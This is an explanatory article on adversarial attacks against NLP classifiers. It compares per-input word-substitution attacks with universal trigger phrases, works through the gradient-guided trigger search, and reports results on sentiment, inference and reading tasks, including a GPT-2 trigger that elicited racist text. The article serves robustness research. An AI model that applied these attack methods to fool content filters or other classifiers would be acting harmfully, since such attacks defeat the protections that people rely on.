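# Lexical and universal text perturbations: do adversarial changes generalise across tasks and models?

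## What is an adversarial change to a text, and in what senses can it be universal?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model err while the correct answer stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. By contrast, a reader can see every edit to a sentence, so people who study attacks on text classifiers have had to decide what else an attacker must leave intact.

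*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and requires the altered version to fool the model while satisfying a set of constraints. The constraints cover meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document may not care if readers notice the changes.

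The condition that the correct answer stays the same is harder to drop, because without it a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct answer too, but there are exceptions. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but a model that classifies text as modern or Early Modern English should change its answer. The correct answer can also stay the same when the meaning changes. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added sentences to the passages of a reading test, which changed what the passages said. They counted the result as valid as long as the new sentence did not contradict the correct answer.

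Published attacks often break this condition. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the edits of two well-known word-swapping attacks preserved meaning, and set 4 as the minimum acceptable score. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have done the same. A survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), cites similar findings that a significant portion of supposedly harmless edits change the correct label or leave human raters in disagreement about it. A high success rate for word swaps is therefore somewhat suspect until someone has checked that the original labels are still correct.

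### One review, two kinds of change

A lexical perturbation changes individual words in one text, most often to near-synonyms. For example, it might change an invented positive film review, "A warm, clever film that earns its ending," to "A warm, canny film that earns its ending." Real cases can be just as small. Morris and colleagues show a classifier that correctly marked a review beginning "Skip the film" as negative, but marked it as positive once "film" became "films". Such an edit is specific to its text, because an attacker can't swap "clever" for "canny" in a review that doesn't contain "clever".

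The other approach leaves the review unchanged and adds text next to it: "zoning tapping fiennes A warm, clever film that earns its ending." A fixed short phrase that an attacker adds unchanged to many inputs is called a trigger, or a suffix if it comes at the end of the input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a sentiment classifier's gradients to find this trigger. Placed in front of positive film reviews, it cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The three words express no opinion of the film, so the correct label stays the same. The search excluded words like "amazing", which would have made the result trivial. A model should keep its original output when this kind of text is added, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*.

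### How the models classify a text

A task is what a model is used to determine about a text, such as its sentiment, its topic, or whether one sentence follows from another. The three architectures relevant here all first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, but they differ in how they combine the vectors into one output.

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, scores short windows of words. In the version described in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), a detector called a filter slides along the text and gives each window of $h$ neighbouring words the score $c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}+b)$, where $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ is the window's word vectors strung together, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The network keeps only each filter's highest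 score and doesn't record where in the text it occurred. Kim used 100 filters for each window size of three, four and five words, so a review of any length is reduced to 300 numbers, from which an output layer computes a probability for each label. One filter might give "earns its ending" a high score whatever the surrounding words are.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads the words in order and updates a running memory. At each word, three gates, learned functions with values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add, and how much of the memory to include in the current output. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020) describes using the final output, or a weighted average of the outputs at each word, to represent the whole text. An early word can affect how the network processes everything after it. Many LSTM classifiers,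 including the sentiment model that Wallace and colleagues attacked, read the text in both directions and combine the results.

A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses self-attention to let every token draw on every other, rather than relying on a fixed window or a running memory. For each token, the network computes a weight for every token in the text and uses the weighted average of their vectors to update that token's own vector. The base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, repeats this in twelve layers. A small output layer then turns the vector of a special marker at the start of the text into label probabilities. Today's large language models are also transformers.

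Models with the same architecture can receive their task in different ways. To build a fine-tuned classifier, a developer takes a pre-trained model such as BERT, adds a new output layer with one output per label, and trains it further on examples of one task. The resulting classifier can perform only that task. A prompt-based classifier receives the task as part of its input. For example, the developer might add "Was this review good or bad?" after a review and compare the probabilities that the language model assigns to "good" and "bad". Changing the question can turn the same model into a topic classifier.

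In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) study Jev, a commercial model that takes a developer's question and the content to judge in separate fields and returns a probability for each permitted answer. They argue that a trigger found on a fine-tuned BERT attacks only the task its developer trained it for, whereas one question-driven model performs many tasks, and a single phrase might threaten all of them.

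### Four things that "universal" can mean

The term "universal" comes from research on images. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single noise patterns that changed a network's prediction on most of the images they were added to. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, write the condition as $k(x+v) \neq k(x)$ for most $x$, where $k$ is the classifier, $v$ the one perturbation and $x$ any input. A universal change is therefore one that the attacker can reuse without refitting, even if it sometimes fails. The term has at least four senses, depending on what the attacker can vary without refitting the change.

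| Universal across | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | only the text | one phrase misleads one model on most film reviews in a test set |
| models | the text and the model | a phrase found on an LSTM also misleads a transformer trained on the same film reviews |
| datasets of one task | the text, its source and usually the model | a phrase found on film reviews also misleads a sentiment classifier for restaurant reviews |
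| tasks | the text and the question | a phrase found on film reviews also misleads a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another |

A change transfers if it succeeds on a model, dataset or task other than the one on which the attacker found it. Evidence for one row of the table is not evidence for the others. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, called their image perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked across images and, reasonably well, across architectures, but the task stayed the same. For text, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, measure "model-to-model" and "task-to-task" transfer separately.

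Transfer across tasks is the least clear of the four, for two reasons. First, fine-tuned classifiers have different weights for each task, so a phrase that transfers from sentiment to inference has also transferred between two models, even if both started from the same BERT. A prompt-based classifier can change tasks without changing weights, so success there shows how one model performs across many questions and doesn't establish that separately trained models share a weakness. Second, success is hard to define. A trigger that pushes reviews towards "negative" has no obvious target among a topic classifier's labels, so researchers often count any change of prediction.

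### A string that works everywhere, and a procedure that does

An attack method can succeed on almost every text and model without producing a reusable phrase. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software package, breaks attacks down into four parts: a goal, such as any wrong label; constraints on the altered text; a transformation that proposes edits; and a search that chooses among them by querying the model. TextFooler, one such attack, ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. In the package's example, it replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and a BERT-based classifier's prediction went from 99% positive to 100% negative.

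The same procedure runs unaltered against CNNs, LSTMs and transformers, but "spotless" is its output for one sentence and one model, and the next review needs a new search. Saying that TextFooler generalises is therefore a claim about the procedure. It is a stronger claim to say that "zoning tapping fiennes" generalises, because the string itself then works again without further effort from the attacker. Wallace and colleagues contrast their triggers with paraphrase rules that other researchers published in 2018. These rules fall somewhere in between, since they can serve for many texts but apply only where a text contains the pattern to rewrite.

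### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate which change to the input would raise the error most. Black-box access only lets the attacker send in texts and read the answers. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores from harder ones where the attacker sees only the final label. It uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may also train a substitute model, attack that one with full access, and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

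Wallace and colleagues needed white-box access to a model to search for a fixed phrase, but afterwards anyone could paste the phrase in front of a review without querying the model. In contrast, a word-by-word attack like TextFooler has to query some model again for every text it alters.

### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier with two labels gets 90 of 100 texts right. An attacker alters all 100. The changes make 27 of the 90 correct answers wrong and none of the 10 wrong answers right.

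The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the change causes the intended error. If only the texts that the model got right before the attack are counted, the rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explicitly uses this base so that a model's ordinary mistakes do not distort the figure. Other papers use the same name for different calculations. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides all wrong answers after the attack by the size of the whole dataset, so it includes the ten errors that the model was already making. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it.

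| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, on correctly classified texts | 27 / 90 | 30% |
| "Attack success rate" in *LimeAttack* | (27 + 10) / 100 | 37% |
| "Attack success rate" in *TextDecepter* | 90% − 63% | 27 points |
| Fooling rate | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| Accuracy under attack | 63 / 100 | 63% |

Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly. It is less ambiguous, but it depends on both the attack's effectiveness and the model's original accuracy. In tests of *TextAttack*, an LSTM scored 77.30% on ordinary film-review sentences and 2.23% under the TextFooler attack, a success rate of about 97% on the sentences it had originally classified correctly.

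The fooling rate is the share of all inputs on which the prediction changes, whether or not it was correct before. Tsymboi and colleagues use it because it requires no correct labels. A change that accidentally corrects a wrong prediction therefore counts as a success for the attacker. A phrase that makes the model call every review "negative" changes the prediction only for reviews it had called positive, roughly half of a balanced set, so the fooling rate can't exceed that share. A fooling rate near 50% on a two-label task can therefore mean that the attack forces every input to one label.

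*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for the share of examples fooling a source model that also fool a target model. If 9 of the 27 successful texts above also misled a second model, this share would be 33%, although only 9 of the original 100 texts would have misled both models.

### The question left open in 2019

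Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on unseen inputs and on unseen models. For reading comprehension, they searched for triggers on one model and tested them on three others, which differed in architecture or in how they represent words. For natural language inference, they searched on two models and tested on a third. The triggers transferred, though imperfectly in some cases. But each target model was trained on the same dataset as the model used to find the trigger, and they leave triggers that are "dataset or even task-agnostic" to future work.

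The restriction matters because models trained on the same texts can come to rely on the same dataset artefact, a word or pattern that happens to go with one label in the training data. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task, "nobody" goes with the label "contradiction", and it was one of the most damaging triggers. A phrase that exploits such an artefact could succeed on every model trained on SNLI and have no effect on other models.

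It is also uncertain whether defences generalise across changes and models. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to answer them correctly. Certified robustness is a guarantee, exact or with a stated probability, that no change within a defined set alters the prediction. Each defence is designed for particular changes and tested on particular models, so one that protects a transformer against synonym swaps may not protect an LSTM against an attack that uses a fixed phrase.

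## Why is a word substitution usually tied to one input and one task?

TextFooler builds each edit from one classifier's scores on many versions of one text. Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for attackers who can see a classifier's confidence scores but not its internals. The attack ranks the words of the text, then replaces them in that order.

To rank the words, TextFooler deletes each one in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label falls. The importance of word $w_i$ in text $X$ with correct label $Y$ is

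$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's score for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. Suppose a classifier scores "A warm, clever film that earns its ending" as 95% positive. Without "clever" the score drops to 70%, so the importance of "clever" is 0.25. Without "warm" it drops to 40%, which flips the prediction, so the importance of "warm" is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler would start with "warm". It skips very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

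TextFooler then collects up to 50 candidate synonyms for the top-ranked word from an existing set of word vectors, which had been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues give a minimum of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack. TextFooler drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It tries each of the others in the text and uses a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the vector for the whole text stays similar to the original.

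If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

### Two other ways to search

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that chooses a replacement for each word before deciding the order of substitution. PWWS looks up each word's synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and picks the one that lowers the correct label's probability the most. It then multiplies that drop by a weight based on the original word's importance, which it measures by replacing the word with an "unknown" marker, and replaces the words with the highest products first. It also swaps names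 of people, places and organisations for the most frequent name of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label. PWWS doesn't check sentence similarity.

The genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 keeps a population of altered versions of the text, favours those closest to fooling the model, combines them and makes further random changes. It can therefore find combinations of swaps that a word-by-word search would miss. Morris and colleagues ran the genetic search and TextFooler's search against BERT on film-review sentences, with the same limits on which swaps were allowed. Under TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success for TextFooler than for the genetic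 attack, which Morris and colleagues attribute to TextFooler's looser limits.

### The same procedure on different models and tasks

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent.

| Task and dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film-review sentences (MR) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
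| Sentiment, full film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Sentiment, business reviews (Yelp) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| Topic of a news item (AG's News) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Real or fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

They also attacked classifiers for entailment (also called natural language inference), which label sentence pairs as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Two LSTM-based models also fell, InferSent from 84.3% to 3.5% and ESIM from 86.5% to 5.1%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs, all three models ended below 10%.

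PWWS was less consistent across tasks. It cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 84.86% to 2.00%, but the accuracy of another LSTM, which sorted questions into ten topics, only fell from 92.00% to 53.00%. Ren and colleagues note that the attack works less well when there are more than two labels.

These attacks can apply to different tasks because the importance formula uses only a text, a correct label and a score. It works the same way whether the label is "positive", "sports" or "contradiction".

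### Why the edit itself stays behind

The damage from a word substitution depends on changing the words that a particular model relies on in a particular text. Jin and colleagues tested this by picking the words at random while keeping the replacement step and the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. The same words may rank differently in importance for another model.

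TextFooler's stopping rule makes the edit even more specific, because the attack ends as soon as the label changes, often when the model only slightly favours the wrong label. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts against BERT. Nine succeeded, and in seven of those BERT's confidence in the wrong label was below 66%. One review praised a film's "clever bits", and changing this to "clever smithereens" moved BERT from 60.8% negative to 50.4% positive. A second classifier with a slightly different boundary between the labels could easily get the altered text right. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, give this as the reason TextFooler's edits to reviews, found by attacking CNN and LSTM classifiers, had little effect on BERT.

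The edit also depends on the task's labels and the model's training data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often words appeared under each label in the training data. On AG's News, which has four topics, the words that TextFooler removed were relatively most frequent under the correct topic 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the words it inserted. The inserted words were also much rarer, with a median of 18 occurrences against 736 for the removed words, and some defences use this gap to detect attacks. A replacement therefore works partly because it is associated with another label in that dataset, and a dataset with different labels may not contain the same association.

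Even within one task, the difficulty of an attack can depend on which label it tries to change. In the fake-news test, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model classify a real article as fake, but much harder to make it classify a fake article as real.

### One sentence, two tasks

A sentiment classifier should label the invented sentence "A kid gives a wonderful performance" as positive. If an entailment classifier receives the same sentence after "A kid in a red hat gives a wonderful performance," it should label the second sentence as following from the first.

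Replacing "kid" with "girl" keeps the sentence positive, so a sentiment classifier that changes its answer is wrong. But the first sentence doesn't establish that the kid is a girl, so an entailment classifier should change its answer to "neutral". Jin and colleagues describe the same kind of error in their own method, which changed a running "kid" to a "girl".

Replacing "wonderful" with "tolerable" changes a text's sentiment, but it shouldn't affect a classifier that only has to decide whether the text is about entertainment or sport.

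A closer synonym, such as "youngster" for "kid", keeps the correct answer to both questions but is more likely to work as an attack on entailment. Deleting "kid" should hardly lower the score for "positive", so TextFooler would probably try "wonderful" first and might never reach "kid". In the entailment task, though, "kid" links the two sentences. Jin and colleagues report that BERT changed its entailment answer when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". Neither swap would be likely to change a sentiment classifier's answer.

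Human judgements also suggest that the same procedure is more likely to change a text's correct label in some tasks than in others. Jin and colleagues asked two people to label original and altered texts, 100 from each of two datasets. The labels for the two versions matched for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI examples. The edits came from attacks on different models, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

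### Turning edits into rules

An edit would be more reusable if it could be turned into a general rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, tried to do this automatically. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into other languages and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's answer. They extracted candidate search-and-replace rules from each paraphrase, some exact ("movie" becomes "film") and some with a grammatical slot ("What" plus any noun becomes "Which" plus that noun). They discarded rules that preserved meaning less than 90% of the time, according to an automatic score. They then chose a small set of the remaining rules that affected as many different texts as possible.

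Each rule had a small effect, turning between 1% and 4% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones in the published examples. Changing "is" to "was" made 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct answers wrong, and changing "movie" to "film" made 2% wrong. These percentages are shares of all the correct answers in the validation data, including those for texts that don't contain the pattern, so the percentage for a rule that changes a rare phrase can't be high.

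The rules changed more answers when combined in sets. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to review the proposed rules and keep up to ten that preserved meaning. These sets changed 14.2% of correct answers to questions about images and 10.9% in sentiment analysis. Rules that the same people wrote themselves changed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. The 1–4% range is accurate for single rules but understates the method's effect when rules are combined.

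Searching separately for each text found more errors than applying a general rule. In another test, people chose the best of five automatic paraphrases for each of 100 correctly answered examples. The chosen paraphrase changed the model's answer and kept the meaning in about 45% of comparisons for image questions and 33% for sentiment. The two tests used different samples, but the gap suggests that a rule misses many of the errors that a paraphrase fitted to one text can cause.

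Some rules were similar across tasks. Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun affected 1% of correct answers in a reading-comprehension model and 3.9% in the image-question model, and contractions such as "What's" also caused errors in both. However, Ribeiro and colleagues searched for rules on each model separately, and they attribute the "Which" errors in the image-question model to the lack of such questions in its training data. Both tasks also consist of questions, and the "Which" rule would change little in a film review. Two of the five printed sentiment rules swap "movie" and "film" and would apply to few texts on other subjects, but others, such as changing "is" to "was", could apply to many kinds of text. Retraining also removed most of the errors. When the researchers added examples altered by the accepted rules to the training data, the error rate on texts altered in the same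 way fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and to 3.4% for sentiment.

### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

All these success rates depend on the assumption that a synonym swap doesn't change the correct answer. Besides the label agreement, Jin and colleagues had evidence for this from judges, who rated each altered text as similar to the original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 for film-review sentences and 0.86 for SNLI.

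Morris and colleagues obtained their much lower ratings by asking instead whether the highlighted changes preserved the meaning. They argue that people tend to call two texts "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meaning is different. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

They then built a stricter version of the attack, TFAdjusted. It uses TextFooler's search but requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, thresholds they chose from human ratings. It also rejects swaps if a grammar checker finds that they add errors. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in per cent.

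| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

On the three sentiment datasets, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to 3.94–4.18. The word-similarity limit caused most of the fall in the success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the rate rose again to 52.9–87.1%, while removing the grammar check made little difference. Most of TextFooler's successes against BERT therefore depended on replacing words with fairly distant neighbours.

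Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that use BERT to generate replacements, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, crowdworkers saw 100 single-word swaps in a short stretch of context and rated from 1 to 7 whether each swap preserved the meaning. An average of 5, "somewhat agree", counted as valid. The share of swaps scoring above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

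The 96–99% figure is an extrapolation from these ratings, since nobody rated the complete altered texts. Hauser and colleagues treated an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and estimated

$$p(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,p_{\text{swap}}^{\,i},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $p_{\text{swap}}$ is the share of single swaps that are valid. With a share of 24%, an attack that changes two words has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has about a 1% chance. Averaged over the actual numbers of changed words, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

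The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than one alone. But if some texts have many words with good synonyms and others have few, valid swaps will cluster, and more texts will be valid throughout than the formula predicts. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but given the low ratings for single swaps, it is unlikely that most of the altered texts keep their meaning.

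Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so a series of small changes can take the text far from the original. When they compared each version with the original instead and kept the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Morris and colleagues set their similarity thresholds where raters agreed on average that the meaning survived. Hauser and colleagues object that this is too strict because it also excludes many acceptable substitutions with lower similarity scores. TFAdjusted's success rates may therefore underestimate how often a valid substitution exists.

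In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) obtained a smaller reduction in attack success by requiring the altered text to look natural. They trained a detector to tell altered texts from originals and allowed only edits that it classified as original. On four datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 61.0–86.6% to 31.4–40.4%. However, the detector was trained on the attacks' output, so this requirement partly tests whether an edit looks like a typical TextFooler edit. An edit can also look natural but change the meaning of the text.

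Xu and colleagues tested whether the correct answer survived, rather than the whole meaning, by showing people altered reviews without the originals and asking for the sentiment. They used 50 reviews for each of three attacks at each of two strengths, but tested TextFooler only at the stronger one. TextFooler did best overall, but Xu and colleagues concluded that all the attacks sometimes succeed by reversing the sentiment, especially in short restaurant reviews with a clear opinion. This is less favourable than the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found on film-review sentences, though both samples are small and the datasets differ. For sentiment, the rate of genuine errors probably lies somewhere between the two columns of the table above.

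The dispute also affects what TextFooler's results can show about generalisation. Its near-total success on CNNs, LSTMs and BERT may not be evidence of a shared weakness, because if an attack can change "riveting" to "baffling", any competent classifier may change its answer, whatever its architecture or task. The results from TFAdjusted, which has stricter constraints, are better evidence that the procedure works across tasks. It still fooled BERT on 5.3% to 13.9% of the sentiment texts it attacked and on 7.2% to 14.8% of the entailment pairs, running a new search for each one.

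## How can one fixed phrase mislead a classifier on almost every input?

TextFooler has to start again for each text because it scores every change by its effect on that text alone. A search for a trigger scores each change by its average effect on many texts, so it selects words that push the model's prediction in the same direction whatever comes after them.

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to call positive reviews negative. The attacker collects positive reviews and looks for the trigger $t$ that makes "negative" as likely as possible on average. Wallace and colleagues write this objective as

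$$\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t;x))\right],$$

where $x$ is a text from the dataset $D$, $t;x$ is the trigger followed by the text, $f$ is the classifier and $\tilde{y}$ is the target label. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives the target label a high probability.

An attacker who would accept any wrong label can instead raise the average loss for the correct label $y$:

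$$\arg\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[L(y, f(t;x))\right].$$

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, tested both versions in work that appeared in the same year.

### How the search finds the words

Trying every phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word triggers. The attacker can use the model's gradient to narrow the choice. For each position in the trigger, the gradient gives the direction in which a small movement of the word's vector would raise the average loss fastest. If $e_i$ is the vector of the current word in position $i$ and $e'$ is the vector of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

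$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L,$$

the inner product of the change in the vector and the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts. The best candidate is the word with the lowest value. *HotFlip* (2017) had introduced this kind of estimate to choose character swaps that fool a classifier.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the current word is at $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$. Moving to a word at $(0, 1)$ changes the vector by $(-1, 1)$, so the estimated change in the loss is $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. Moving to a word at $(2, 0)$ gives $+0.5$. The word at $(0, 1)$ should therefore bring the model closer to the target label, while the word at $(2, 0)$ should take it further away.

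For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues started with "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews. They used the formula to shortlist 20 replacements for each position, ran the model to measure the loss with each one, and kept the best. They repeated this on new batches until the trigger stopped changing. The shortlist matters because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one word for another can be a large one. Testing more candidates greatly improved the results. For the longer reading-comprehension triggers, it also helped to keep several promising phrases at each step instead of one.

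Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers. Behjati and colleagues used a slightly different step, moving the word's vector along the gradient and then picking the real word nearest to the new position. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method, but it took longer to converge.

### What the triggers did on each task

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Wallace and colleagues measured on unseen texts whose correct label is the one given. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews. The SNLI rows are averages over three models, with a one-word trigger in front of the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair.

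| Dataset and correct label | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2 | 29.1 |
| SST, negative | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6 | 23.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | championship | 89.94 | 0.55 |
| SNLI, entailment | nobody | 89.94 | 0.23 |
| SNLI, neutral | nobody | 82.46 | 7.53 |
| SNLI, contradiction | joyously | 85.43 | 68.30 |

Longer triggers were much more effective in sentiment analysis. A one-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

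For reading comprehension, the researchers used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They placed a false answer inside the trigger and counted a success only if the model gave exactly that answer. A trigger containing "new york" succeeded on 46.7% of "where" questions, compared with 16.9% for "new york" alone. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" while keeping the other words gave a rate of 49.2%, so much of the effect came from the surrounding words. They also attacked GPT-2, a language model that continues a text. With a six-token trigger as the prompt, 63 of 100 continuations contained an explicitly racist statement.

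Wallace and colleagues ran a separate search for each task and, within a task, for each target label or type of question, so no single phrase in these results covers several tasks.

### Words that go with a label

SNLI is the clearest example of why a trigger works across a whole dataset. Researchers built it by showing crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asking them to write one hypothesis that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers used a few shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For hypotheses that must be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since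 their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

These habits reveal the label. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Without the premise, it could not work out whether the hypothesis followed from it.

Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word goes with a label by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

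$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero if the two are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than expected, and negative if they occur together less often.

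The next table uses invented counts from 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. The last two columns give the PMI with "contradiction", using natural logarithms, before and after adding 100 to every count.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI | PMI with 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 3 | 96 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| man | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| outdoors | 80 | 10 | 10 | −1.20 | −0.19 |
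| zeppelin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

For "nobody", the calculation is $\log\left[(96/3000) / (100/3000 \times 1000/3000)\right] = \log 2.88 \approx 1.06$. "Zeppelin" scores higher on the raw counts, though it occurs only once. Adding 100 to each count, as Gururangan and colleagues did, brings the score for "zeppelin" close to zero and leaves "nobody" at the top.

Verma and Agarwal (2024) report in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* that 96% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. A model trained on this data can lower its loss by treating "nobody" as evidence of contradiction regardless of the premise. If it learns to do this, an attacker can push it towards predicting contradiction by adding the word to any hypothesis.

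Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by their PMI with each label and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and all ten triggers listed for that label were above the 97th percentile. For neutral, eight of ten were above the 98th. But for entailment, five of ten were below the 85th, and one was at the 22nd. The triggers also mostly failed to produce entailment, so the link with PMI is strongest for the labels where the attack worked.

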